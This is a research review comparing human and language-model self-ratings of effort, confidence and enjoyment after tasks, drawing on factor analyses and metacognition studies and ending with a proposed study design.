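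The meaning of the general factor is less certain. Judge and colleagues suggested that it might be a broad form of neuroticism, and Arens and Preckel describe it as a blend of all three traits. In grade 13, however, the self-efficacy statements generally loaded more strongly on it (.56 to .90) than those for self-esteem (.37 to .56) or neuroticism (−.45 to −.59), so it leaned towards competence. Arens and Preckel also acknowledge that the factor may include response habits, because the students gave all the answers themselves.

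### From general views to a single task

In these factor analyses, each row of data is a person. The correlation of .76 means that children who rate their own maths ability higher also tend to like maths more. It doesn't show that an individual child enjoys the problems that go well more than the ones that go badly. The same child might enjoy a puzzle they fail to solve and be bored by a sum they know is right.

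General views also build up over many tasks. Students who often succeed in maths may gradually come to like it. General ability and liking would then be highly correlated even if success and enjoyment were only loosely related on any given day.

The difference between the questions is clearest for self-esteem. The Rosenberg statements measure its level, whereas the seven-question form measures how a task affected it. A person with high self-esteem can still feel worse about themselves after failing an exam, and a high score on the Rosenberg scale would not reveal this. None of these questionnaires covers how well someone understood a particular problem or how sure they are of one answer. Researchers have to question people about a task they have just done to find that out.

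## How people rate effort, confidence and enjoyment after a task

Psychologists who study emotion, motivation and learning have asked people to rate a single experience or a task they have just done. Their questions differ from the seven on Bhattacharyya and colleagues' form, but together they cover effort, understanding, confidence and enjoyment. The results don't suggest that these ratings divide cleanly into competence and feeling, mainly because people who report high effort can report either high or low confidence, depending on which kind of effort they have in mind.

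### Appraisals of emotional events

Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace their question about understanding to a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, in which people recalled times when they had felt each of 15 emotions and rated each situation. In *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) explain that they had proposed eight dimensions and found six.

| Dimension | What the person rates |
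|---|---|
| Pleasantness | How pleasant or enjoyable the situation was |
| Anticipated effort | How much effort they felt they needed to make |
| Attentional activity | Whether they tried to attend to the situation or put it out of mind |
| Certainty | How sure they were about what was happening |
| Human agency | Whether they or someone else was responsible and in control |
| Situational control | Whether circumstances beyond anyone's control determined events |

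Pleasantness, effort and certainty were three separate dimensions. In the 1988 study, the question "how well did you understand what was happening around you?" belonged to certainty, so understanding and effort were in different dimensions, although both are competence ratings on the models' form.

The six dimensions in the 1985 study were uncorrelated, so they could not have formed larger groups. In the 1988 study, which allowed correlations, 240 Stanford students each recalled an unpleasant experience and answered 19 questions about it, which the researchers reduced to nine scales. More unpleasant experiences tended to require more effort. Effort also correlated with importance and with obstacles to what the person wanted.

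That links a competence rating to an affective one, but the experiences included car crashes and the deaths of friends. Pleasantness ratings averaged 2.3 on an 11-point scale, which left little room for differences. Effort and pleasantness might be related quite differently in people doing a word puzzle.

A broader set of questions produced even more factors. In *Development and Validation of a Self-Report Cognitive Appraisal Scale*, Yanchus (2006) adapted the 1985 questions into a 65-item questionnaire and gave it to 404 people. Parallel analysis indicated nine factors. Appraisal research gives reasons to ask about effort, understanding and pleasantness, but the grouping into competence and affect doesn't come from these results.

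### Enjoyment, competence and effort after a game

The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory is a questionnaire about an activity someone has just finished. It has separate scales for enjoyment, competence, effort and pressure. In one test, 116 people filled it in after a competitive game of basketball free throws.

The researchers tested a model with a factor for each of the four scales and a general factor, intrinsic motivation, above them. They tentatively concluded that it fitted the answers adequately. The alternatives they tried were not significantly better.

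In this kind of model, the scales correlate only through the general factor, so the correlation between two scales is the product of their loadings on it. Suppose the loadings are .8 for enjoyment, .7 for competence and .6 for effort. Competence then correlates .56 with enjoyment and .42 with effort. If competence and effort formed a group of their own, they would correlate more strongly than .42, and the model would fit worse.

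The adequate fit is therefore some evidence against a strong division between competence and feeling, but it is weak. A sample of 116 people is small for such a test, and people may enjoy a sports contest mainly when they play well. The inventory's effort questions also measure how hard people tried, which isn't the same as how hard the game was.

### Effort that a task requires and effort that a person chooses

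The best account of this difference is *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* (Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson, 2006). It begins with the psychologist William James's question of whether people run from a bear because they are frightened or are frightened because they run.

Fear and running occur together whether fear causes running or running causes fear, so Koriat and colleagues suggest using running speed to tell which is the cause. If fear causes running, people who run faster should be less afraid afterwards, because they have escaped the danger. If running causes fear, they should be more afraid.

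Koriat and colleagues apply the same reasoning to effort and confidence. If a student spends longer on an exercise because it counts double in the exam, the extra effort, which they call goal-driven, should raise her confidence. If she spends longer because she keeps getting stuck, the effort is data-driven and should lower her confidence.

People seem to draw conclusions about themselves from how hard a task was. Koriat and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which participants recalled either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves as less assertive, presumably because finding twelve examples was hard.

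Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2014) reported that adults can respond to both kinds of effort in the same situation, and studied how this ability develops. Children first have to learn that effort and ability differ. Nicholls (1978) described how young children tend to assume that whoever tries hardest is cleverest. They understand only later that someone who gets the same result with less effort is probably more able.

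The wording of a question can be enough to make people report either the effort a task required or the effort they chose to invest. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko, 2023) summarizes an experiment by Koriat's group in which people studied 60 pairs of words. After each pair, they rated their effort and how likely they were to remember the pair. One group rated the effort required, and the other rated the effort they chose to invest. The instructions and a practice session explained the kind of effort each group was to rate.

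Higher effort went with lower confidence and worse recall in the first group, but with slightly higher confidence and slightly better recall in the second.

A follow-up produced a similar reversal when participants watched someone else study. They expected the person to remember a pair better after brief study when they thought about the effort the pair required, but after long study when they thought about the effort the person chose to make. An observer can't feel another person's effort, so these judgements must come from beliefs about what effort means. People may use the same beliefs when they rate themselves.

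Translation can add to the ambiguity because languages emphasize different parts of such concepts, as Endres, Bender and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*. They developed separate questions for the effort people intentionally put in and the load they passively perceive, so that researchers could compare answers across languages.

### Both kinds of effort after one lecture

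In a study by Van Kessel and colleagues, 182 people watched an 11-minute introductory statistics lecture, then rated both how much mental effort it required and how much they chose to invest. They also rated how much they liked the lecture, how willing they would be to watch another, and how often they had felt each of 20 emotions. They estimated their score on a memory test before and after taking it.

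Required and chosen effort correlated at .35, probably because people tend to invest what a task demands. The positive correlation counts against an earlier proposal by Koriat's group that people divide a given amount of effort into a required part and a chosen part. If they did, the correlation should be negative, because a larger required part would leave less for the chosen part.

Since the two kinds of effort overlap, each can hide the other's relationship with confidence. Van Kessel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which show how two ratings relate among people with the same value of a third. For ratings x and y and a third rating z,

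partial r = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

The effort people chose to invest in the lecture correlated only .13 with the score they expected before the test. The effort they felt the lecture required correlated .35 with chosen effort and −.41 with the expected score. Controlling for required effort raises the correlation between chosen effort and expected score to (.13 + .14) / .85 = .32. Among people who found the lecture equally demanding, those who chose to invest more effort tended to expect a higher score.

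| Rating or score | Partial correlation with required effort | Partial correlation with chosen effort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score before the test | −.49 | .32 |
| Estimated score after the test | −.38 | .16 |
| Actual score | −.36 | .10 |
| Liking | −.27 | .43 |
| Willingness to watch another | −.17 | .42 |
| Positive emotions | −.06 | .50 |
| Negative emotions | .30 | −.12 |

Chosen effort was more closely related to enjoyment than to expected performance, and was not reliably related to actual performance. Van Kessel and colleagues suggest that people dislike effort when a task forces it on them, but may even value it when they feel in control. People may also prefer not to admit that they chose to work hard at something they disliked. Enjoyment could also increase effort, since someone who enjoys a lecture will find it easier to pay attention.

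The order of the questions mattered for at least one relationship. Required effort correlated positively with positive emotions when people rated effort first, and negatively when they rated emotions first, although the negative correlation was not statistically significant. The groups were small (73 and 55 people), but the result suggests that answering one question can change what people mean by their answer to the next.

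### The factors in the lecture ratings

Van Kessel and colleagues report correlations, not factors, but the correlations are enough to calculate how the eight self-ratings group. The two largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are about 3.2 and 1.9, and the rest are below 1. With eight unrelated ratings and 182 people, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.5 by chance, so parallel analysis keeps two factors.

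The table shows approximate loadings on the first two principal components, after a rotation that keeps them uncorrelated.

| Self-rating | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | .9 | 0 |
| Liking | .8 | .3 |
| Willingness to watch another | .8 | .2 |
| Chosen effort | .7 | −.3 |
| Expected score before the test | .4 | .8 |
| Estimated score after the test | .2 | .8 |
| Required effort | .3 | −.8 |
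| Negative emotions | 0 | −.5 |

The first component is mostly enjoyment and the second mostly expected performance. This is the closest these studies come to a split between affect and competence, and it appears in ratings of a single task. But required effort goes with low expected performance, as it should if effort is a reversed rating of competence, while chosen effort goes with enjoyment.

Positive and negative emotions were uncorrelated (r = .00), so a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant would have combined two separate responses. Negative emotions were more closely associated with low expectations than with disliking the lecture.

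Before the test, people who liked the lecture more also expected higher scores. This correlation (.47) was slightly stronger than the one between expected score and required effort (−.41). Liking was only weakly correlated with the actual score (.13), so people who liked the lecture tended to be more optimistic than their results justified. They may have taken their enjoyment as a sign that they had learned something.

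The second component might partly result from the response format, since people gave both score estimates as percentages on the same kind of slider. The study also had no question about understanding or general ability.

### Which rating predicts a right answer?

Three online experiments compared effort, difficulty and confidence more directly. The 746 participants each worked on one of three kinds of problem. Some did 17 misleading word problems, such as finding the length of a row of 25 soldiers standing 3 metres apart (72 metres, not 75). Others did 30 puzzles in which they had to find the piece not needed to make a shape, or 36 in which they had to recognize a rotated figure.

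The researchers randomly assigned people to rate how much effort they had invested in each problem, how much effort it required, how difficult it was, or how confident they were in their answer. People gave one rating after each problem, from 0 to 100, or from 20 to 100 for confidence in the two picture tasks. The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with that person's response times and accuracy.

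The measure of correctness was Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which compares pairs of a right and a wrong answer. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating minus the share in which it has the lower one, leaving out ties. Without ties, gamma converts directly to the measure used for language models:

AUROC = (1 + gamma) / 2

| Rating | Correlation with response time | Gamma for right answers | Approximate AUROC, with effort and difficulty reversed |
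|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −.21 | .41 | .71 |
| Difficulty | .41 | −.32 | .66 |
| Required effort | .46 | −.25 | .63 |
| Chosen effort | .49 | −.18 | .59 |

Across the three experiments, confidence predicted right answers better than either effort rating, but its advantage over difficulty was not statistically significant. Effort and difficulty followed response time more closely than confidence did. People who judge their effort by time will sometimes be misled, because a long attempt can be right and a quick one wrong. On the word problems, which tend to produce quick mistakes, chosen effort had no reliable link with correctness (−.06).

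Response time alone does not seem to explain the link between effort and confidence. If it did, required effort and confidence would correlate at about .46 × −.21 = −.10. *The Relation Between Student's Effort and Monitoring Judgments During Learning* (Baars and Wijnia, 2020) reports an average correlation of −.35 across earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks, but it suggests that people also rely on other cues, such as how complicated a problem looks. In the rotation task, people reported more effort and less confidence when the figure was rotated further.

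A correlation of −.35 means that effort and confidence share only about 12 percent of their variance. The correlation was stronger for problem solving than for learning pairs of words. It was not statistically significant when researchers manipulated people's reasons for making an effort, for instance by making some items more important. This fits Koriat and colleagues' theory, but it doesn't show that the correlation changed sign.

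*The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (David, Biwer and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that had also measured what people learned. It estimated a path of −.19 from effort to people's judgements of their learning, and a path of .29 from those judgements to actual learning. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between effort and learning of about −.05. Effort ratings are therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned, and confidence ratings already capture most of the information they contain.

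David and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that asked about actively invested effort and studies that worded the question differently. *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation*, an overview that summarizes their work, attributes this to the small number of studies of each kind.

Another explanation is that people don't notice the difference in wording unless someone points it out. In the three online experiments, required and chosen effort were similarly related to response time and correctness, with no statistically significant differences. Participants in the word-pair experiment had practised with an explanation of required or chosen effort, and those in the lecture study saw both questions. Someone who sees only "How much effort did you invest?" may partly rate how difficult the problem was.

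### One person across many tasks

The word-pair and problem-solving experiments followed each person across many items, so they can show how people's ratings relate to particular answers. In the lecture study, each person rated one lecture, so the correlations describe differences between people. Greater required effort went with lower confidence in both kinds of study, so the link is unlikely to exist only because some people find everything hard and are generally unsure of themselves.

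The link between enjoyment and confidence is less certain. The more people liked the statistics lecture, the higher the scores they expected, but they may have liked statistics and been good at it for years. Research on exam emotions has the same limitation. Students who report more joy, hope and pride about tests also report more self-efficacy and effort, but these reports may reflect a lasting attitude to exams rather than how students feel when a particular question goes well.

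The problem-solving experiments also don't show whether a person's effort, confidence and enjoyment ratings rise and fall together, because each participant gave only one kind of rating. To find out, researchers would need to collect all the ratings from each person after every problem and subtract that person's averages before comparing them. They would also need to ask separately about the effort a problem required and the effort the person chose to put in, because answers to a single effort question could correlate with confidence in one person and enjoyment in another.

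## Does the structure in models match the human one?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues likened their two factors to human self-assessment but didn't say which features had to match. The table compares seven features, using the closest human results available.

| Feature | People | Models | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of factors | Two for ability and liking in a school subject, six or more in broad appraisal questionnaires | Two in five models, one in five, unclear in two | Partly |
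| Where effort belongs | Required effort with expected performance, chosen effort with enjoyment | With understanding, ability and confidence | Only for required effort |
| Link between effort and confidence | Negative for required effort, weakly positive for chosen effort | Negative in seven models, positive in three | Only for required effort |
| Correlation between the factors | .76 for ability and liking in maths | Unpublished | Unknown |
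| Place of self-esteem | About equally close to self-efficacy and to negative emotion | With pleasantness and goals | Partly |
| Best predictor of a right answer | Confidence | Usually effort or ability | No |
| What one row of data stands for | Usually a person | One answer by one model | No |

The correlation between the factors is unpublished, but the method for counting factors limits how high it could be. With four competence ratings and three affective ones, the second eigenvalue falls below 1 once the factors correlate at more than about .71, even if the loadings are perfect. The usual form of parallel analysis would then keep only one factor, so the correlation was probably below about .71 in the five models with two factors.

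Ability and liking overlapped so much in the German third graders that a model with the same overlap would have fallen in the one-factor group. A single factor is therefore not necessarily the less human result. GPT and Claude may even separate competence from feeling more sharply than children do. The comparison is rough because the children rated school subjects and the models rated tasks.

### Why effort beats confidence in models but not in people

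In three online experiments on problem solving, Hoch and colleagues (2023) found that people's confidence predicted correct answers better than either kind of effort rating did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite this result in their literature review, but in the models they tested, effort was usually the better predictor.

Much of the conflict may come from pooling different kinds of task. Each person in the experiments worked on one kind of problem, and the researchers calculated how well the ratings predicted that person's right answers. The AUROCs for models cover many kinds of task, so a rating can get a high AUROC just by being higher for chess than for fables. Effort ratings are especially likely to benefit from this, since the twelve models agreed much more closely on which tasks take effort than on any other rating. Once the researchers controlled for how hard each question looked,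 effort was no longer the best predictor.

Models also rated their confidence 10 out of 10 more than a third of the time, which limited how well the ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones.

The mismatch is smaller in the study's strongest models. In GPT and Claude, confidence was the best predictor in more domains than any other rating. On standard tasks, resolution (how much accuracy differs between answers with different ratings) was similar for confidence (.018 in GPT, .026 in Claude) and effort (.016 in GPT, .032 in Claude). Effort did clearly better only on the hard tasks, especially in GPT. A fair test would compare the two ratings in one model on one kind of problem, as the human experiments did.

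### Chosen effort that behaves like required effort

Bhattacharyya and colleagues meant to ask about the effort a model chooses to make. But in seven models, effort ratings were higher where ability and confidence were lower, which is the pattern people show when rating how much effort a task requires.

The models may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended, since "how much effort did you expend" doesn't mention choice. People seem to do the same when nobody explains the difference, as in Hoch and colleagues' experiments.

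So the models may resemble people who are asked about effort without an explanation of the question. That would be a real similarity, but it would undermine the argument that the effort rating captures more than difficulty.

The sign of the link between effort and ability ratings also depends on the setting. In their review, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the psychologist John Nicholls (1984), who argued that people distinguish effort from ability when they compete or take a test of a valued skill. On noncompetitive tasks, people judge their ability partly by how hard they tried and how much they learned, so the two ratings can merge. A positive link in a small model is therefore not obviously an error by human standards.

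It isn't clear that a model chooses its effort at all. One behavioural measure of effort is how much reasoning a model writes before answering, but this can reflect what the task demands. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared this measure with people's response times in a content moderation task that involved choosing between two offensive posts. When the posts were similarly offensive, people took longer and models wrote more. The models reacted more sharply, and some close decisions took five to ten times as much reasoning as others.

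Prompts can change a model's effort without changing the task. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models that a task was meaningless. The models wrote shorter answers, and GPT-4o judged that they showed less effort. The prospect of losing money made the answers longer.

Models can be tested in the way Koriat and colleagues proposed for people. A researcher could raise the stakes on some problems without changing the problems themselves, then ask the model to rate its effort and confidence. If the effort rating includes chosen effort, it should rise with the stakes while confidence stays level or rises too. If the rating tracks only difficulty, it should stay the same even when the model writes more. Nobody appears to have tried this with the seven-question form.

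### Larger models are not like older children

The smallest models had one factor and several larger ones had two, which can be compared to the way children learn to distinguish being good at something from liking it. The direction of the effort result also seems to fit, since young children tend to assume that whoever tries hardest is cleverest, and in the three smallest models high effort went with high ability.

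The human evidence doesn't support this well. In the largest study, competence and liking did not separate further with age, and other researchers found both factors in preschoolers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also cite a 1976 study in which children showed signs, as early as first grade, of seeing effort and ability as inversely related.

Model size is also a poor substitute for age. An older child is the same child with more experience, but LLaMA 3B and LLaMA 70B are separate models, and both learned from text written mostly by adults. The two 30B versions of Qwen have different numbers of factors even though they are the same size. A better test for development would be to give the form to copies of one model saved at successive stages of training.

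If small models rate everything high on some questions and low on others, a second factor could also appear in larger models' ratings just because they use the scales more consistently, even if they distinguish competence from feeling in the same way as small models.

### People and models rating confidence on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares confidence in people and chatbots. In its five studies, both groups answered the same questions and rated how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives the AUROC of those ratings, pooled over all answers from each group.

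| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | .52 | .55 | .60 | – | – |
| Predicting Oscar winners | .58 | .75 | .58 | – | – |
| Recognizing sketches | .79 | .76 | .74 | – | – |
| General trivia | .50 | .57 | .62 | .65 | .48 |
| Trivia about one university | .52 | .54 | .58 | .52 | .54 |

The task mattered at least as much as who was answering. Everyone could tell good guesses from bad ones on the sketches, but hardly anyone could on the university questions, which used data that wasn't available online.

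How people rank against models depends on whether the responses are pooled. In the pooled figures for the university questions, people did no better than any model. When the researchers instead calculated an AUROC for each person and each run of a model, people averaged .57, ahead of Sonnet and Haiku at .53. Pooling disadvantages people because one person's "80 percent" may mean the same as another's "60 percent", whereas repeated runs of one model use the scale more consistently. The individual figures are noisier, though, because each respondent answered at most a few dozen questions.

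People and models differed more clearly in what they learned from doing a task. In the sketch study, respondents estimated their score out of 20 before and after the main round.

| | Correct guesses | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT and people had almost the same score and the same expectations, but only people's estimates became more accurate. Gemini recognized about one sketch in twenty and was more confident afterward. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of solving a problem, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack this information. However, Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both trivia studies, while people's did not improve on the general trivia.

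People and models were often confident about the same things. Across the sketched words, people's average confidence correlated .88 with ChatGPT's. But the accuracy of the two also correlated .87, so both may just have recognized which drawings were easy. On the general trivia, the correlations between people's confidence and each model's were only .17 to .46.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions from high school to expert level and compared the results with human data from 2008. Like people, the models tended to be too confident on hard questions. Their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did, although the human data came from different questions.

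Answering the questions seems to contribute to inaccurate self-ratings. In an additional test, GPT-4o answered sets of ten factual questions from two collections. It got 74 percent right on one and 36 percent on the other, but its average estimate of its score was 78 percent for both. When it saw the same questions and only had to estimate how many it could answer, its average estimates were 75 and 25 percent. In the sketch study, both chatbots' estimates were also worse after the task. This finding is relevant to the seven-question form because the model answers the question and rates itself in the same reply.

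On the science questions, separating the estimate from the answer roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 27 to 15 percentage points in LLaMA, 33 to 14 in Claude and 23 to 13 in GPT-4o. (The published table swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o.) But a single estimate for ten questions can't show which answers are wrong, so it can't replace ratings of single answers.

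*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a larger online experiment in which people got 66 percent of the questions right and thought they had got 70 percent. Models with similar accuracy overestimated their accuracy far more. Cash and colleagues found smaller and less consistent differences, and in 13 of their 24 comparisons the models' overall estimates were closer to the truth than people's. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

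### The nearest comparison that involves feeling

Nobody appears to have published a study in which people and models do the same tasks and then rate how pleasant the tasks were. The closest is a study of motivation by Nahum and colleagues, who recruited 162 people to judge 60 tasks, such as planning a holiday or counting to a billion. Some participants rated how motivated a typical human would be to do each task, and others rated how motivated a typical AI system would be.

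The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated .47 with participants' judgements about humans and .39 with their judgements about AI. Those two sets of judgements were unrelated (−.13), so the models' ratings partly followed both. For example, participants expected humans to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, and the models rated themselves as highly motivated to do it.

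The participants never did the tasks or rated their own motivation, so the study compares models' self-ratings with people's beliefs about motivation and can't show whether several ratings group in the same way in models and humans. Still, a correlation of .47 with beliefs about humans is what one would expect if models had learned from text which activities people enjoy.

### The best case for a resemblance

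The human data closest to the seven-question form come from the statistics lecture, after which people rated their effort, enjoyment and expected score. Their ratings formed two factors, enjoyment and expected performance, with required effort counting negatively toward expected performance. The five two-factor models grouped their ratings in much the same way. Since the people answered mostly different questions, shared wording alone can't explain the similarity.

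Nahum and colleagues found a related division using different questions. Before each of 1,305 small tasks, models rated their interest, eagerness for the challenge, the task's value, confidence in their ability, and fear of doing badly. The first three loaded on one factor (.84 to .91), which they call "want". Confidence (.90) and fear (−.91) loaded on the other, "able".

Fear is a feeling, but in the models its ratings group with those of competence. Similarly, people's negative emotions after the lecture were linked more closely to low expectations than to dislike. This shared pattern counts against the labels "competence" and "affect". For both models and people, it might be better to distinguish ratings of wanting or enjoying a task from ratings of doing it well.

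The evidence for two factors in this study is fairly weak. The eigenvalues were 3.81 and .77, so the usual form of parallel analysis would keep only one factor. Nahum and colleagues kept two because the second eigenvalue exceeded 1 in most of the individual models. They also report that the two factors correlate at .66.

In these models, the motivation ratings did predict behaviour. When the models chose between pairs of tasks in separate conversations, they had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points out of 100 higher than the other.

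Human studies differ in how many factors they find, so it is unfair to demand an exact match from models. But the human results vary so widely that almost any pair of overlapping factors would match one of them. For the claim of resemblance to be testable, researchers need to say in advance which human structure they expect the models to have.

### What else could produce two similar factors

Several causes could make models' ratings look like people's, and more than one may be at work.

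| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word meanings | The same factors appear when a model rates someone else's work | Have the model fill in the form for another solver |
| Task difficulty and topic | The factors weaken among questions of the same kind and difficulty | Vary difficulty and topic separately, and analyse ratings within tasks |
| Question format | The affective factor changes when every question has the same kind of scale | Ask each question on both kinds of scale |
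| Trained manner of self-description | The factors depend on post-training and are clearer in self-ratings than in ratings of others | Compare copies of one model before and after post-training |
| Self-monitoring | Ratings predict the model's own errors better than another model's | Compare both predictions on equally difficult questions |

Self-ratings could rise and fall together because of language patterns the model has learned, without the model checking anything. Xu and colleagues found that models expressed more confidence when told to answer as an expert and less when told to answer as a layman, while their accuracy hardly changed. Confidence can therefore depend on how the prompt describes the model instead of how well the model performs, though this doesn't prove that ordinary self-ratings arise the same way.

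Differences in difficulty and topic could produce two factors by themselves. If a model's competence ratings depend only on how hard a question is, and its affective ratings only on how appealing the topic is, the correlation between the factors will depend only on how difficulty and appeal are correlated in the tasks the researcher chose. The factors will merge if the dull tasks are also the hardest, and will be uncorrelated if every topic has the same mix of easy and hard questions.

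Topic can clearly matter this much. In Nahum and colleagues' study, task category explained 68 percent of the variation in motivation ratings. But all twelve models in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study did the same tasks, and they didn't all have two factors. Pleasantness must have followed difficulty in some models but not in others, and the task list alone can't explain why.

Question format is a concern for current models too, because the design of the rating scale affects leading models' confidence and how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). In people, format can't be the whole explanation, because the German children used one scale for everything and still distinguished ability from liking. No one has published the equivalent result for models.

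Post-training could teach a model to sound modest about its feelings and sure of its skills, or to sound enthusiastic about everything. This would explain why two versions of Qwen of the same size differ. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn about human motivation from ordinary text, and that later training shapes how well their ratings fit people's expectations of AI. Comparing a model before and after post-training would test this, although a model may not fill in a form reliably before post-training.

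Self-monitoring is the most interesting explanation but has the least support so far. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve problems from six tests, then ran a factor analysis with the models, rather than ratings, as the variables. On factual questions, one factor explained most of the pattern. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

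The researchers then took each pair of models and checked whether the more confident one did better on the questions where the two disagreed. The link was tiny, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences in overall accuracy. Claude's yes or no therefore predicted its own results no better than it predicted Gemini's. Mathematics was only an apparent exception, because reasoning models were solving the problems while deciding whether they could.

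This is strong evidence against models having private knowledge of their abilities before a task, but it is less informative about ratings given afterwards, when a model can also use the answer it has just written. The models' replies also left out useful information. On three of the six tests, a simple program using surface features of a model's reasoning predicted success better than the model's own yes or no.

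Most of these explanations also apply to people. People have beliefs about what effort means and use them even when judging someone else, and they find some topics more appealing than others. If shared beliefs produce the two factors in both people and models, the resemblance is real but doesn't show that models monitor themselves. Cash and colleagues make the same point about confidence, since similar accuracy can come from quite different processes.

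### A study that could settle the question

People and models would have to do the same problems and fill in the same form. Two hundred people could each do about 100 problems over several sessions, without being told which answers were right. The problems should cover several topics, each with easy, medium and hard questions, so that difficulty and topic vary independently.

Each rating needs at least three questions, some of them reversed. For confidence, respondents might rate how sure they are and, as a reversed question, how likely a mistake is. Required and chosen effort need separate questions and a short explanation. Counting them separately gives eight ratings and at least 24 questions, which is too many for a person to answer after every problem. Each person could instead answer a random selection each time, as long as every pair of questions appears together often enough to calculate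 their correlation.

Every rating should use both a unipolar and a bipolar scale. Pleasantness could run from "not at all pleasant" to "very pleasant" and from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant". Ability could run from "none" to "a great deal" and from "far too little" to "more than enough". If questions group by scale rather than by meaning, the grouping is a result of the response format.

**Order and repetition.** Models should answer all the questions in one reply, as people do, and also answer each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that no rating can influence another. People can't start afresh for each question, and Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which reporting an emotion changed people's emotional response. Some participants should therefore answer the affective questions only occasionally, to check for this effect.

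**Another solver.** In one condition, people and models would see someone else's answer and rate that solver on the same form. These ratings would show how much of the structure comes from general beliefs about tasks. If the solver's own ratings contain private information, they should predict errors better than the observer's ratings among equally difficult questions. People may show two factors both when judging themselves and when judging others, so the study should compare how much their ratings change between the two conditions and whether models' ratings change in the same way.

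Raising the reward on randomly chosen problems would separate chosen effort from required effort. Response time in people and reasoning length in models would measure effort independently of the ratings.

The researchers should subtract each respondent's average for each kind of task, then fit one-factor and two-factor solutions and report the correlation between the two factors. Each model should count as one respondent, even if it is run a hundred times. Cash and colleagues list the similarity of repeated answers as a limitation of their own work.

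The researchers should compare Tucker's congruence coefficient between the model's factors and the human ones with the coefficient between two random halves of the human sample. If the halves reach .97 and the model reaches .85, the model differs from people more than groups of people differ from each other. The researchers should also compare the model with individuals, because a model far from the human average might still fall within the normal range. They would then test measurement invariance, first for the pattern of loadings and then for their size. Intercepts need to be equal only for claims about levels, such as whether models enjoy tasks more than people do.

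The claim of a close resemblance would still hold if the same factors appeared within tasks and on both kinds of scale, with similar loadings for the two kinds of effort and a similar correlation between factors. Self-monitoring would be the better explanation only if models' ratings also predicted the models' errors better than an observer's ratings did. If they did not, and the factors were equally clear in ratings of another solver, shared language and visible difficulty would be enough to explain the factors.

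None of this would be very expensive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that using the commercial models in all their experiments cost around $800. Recruiting 200 people for three hours each would cost £5,400 before fees, at the £9 an hour that Nahum and colleagues paid.
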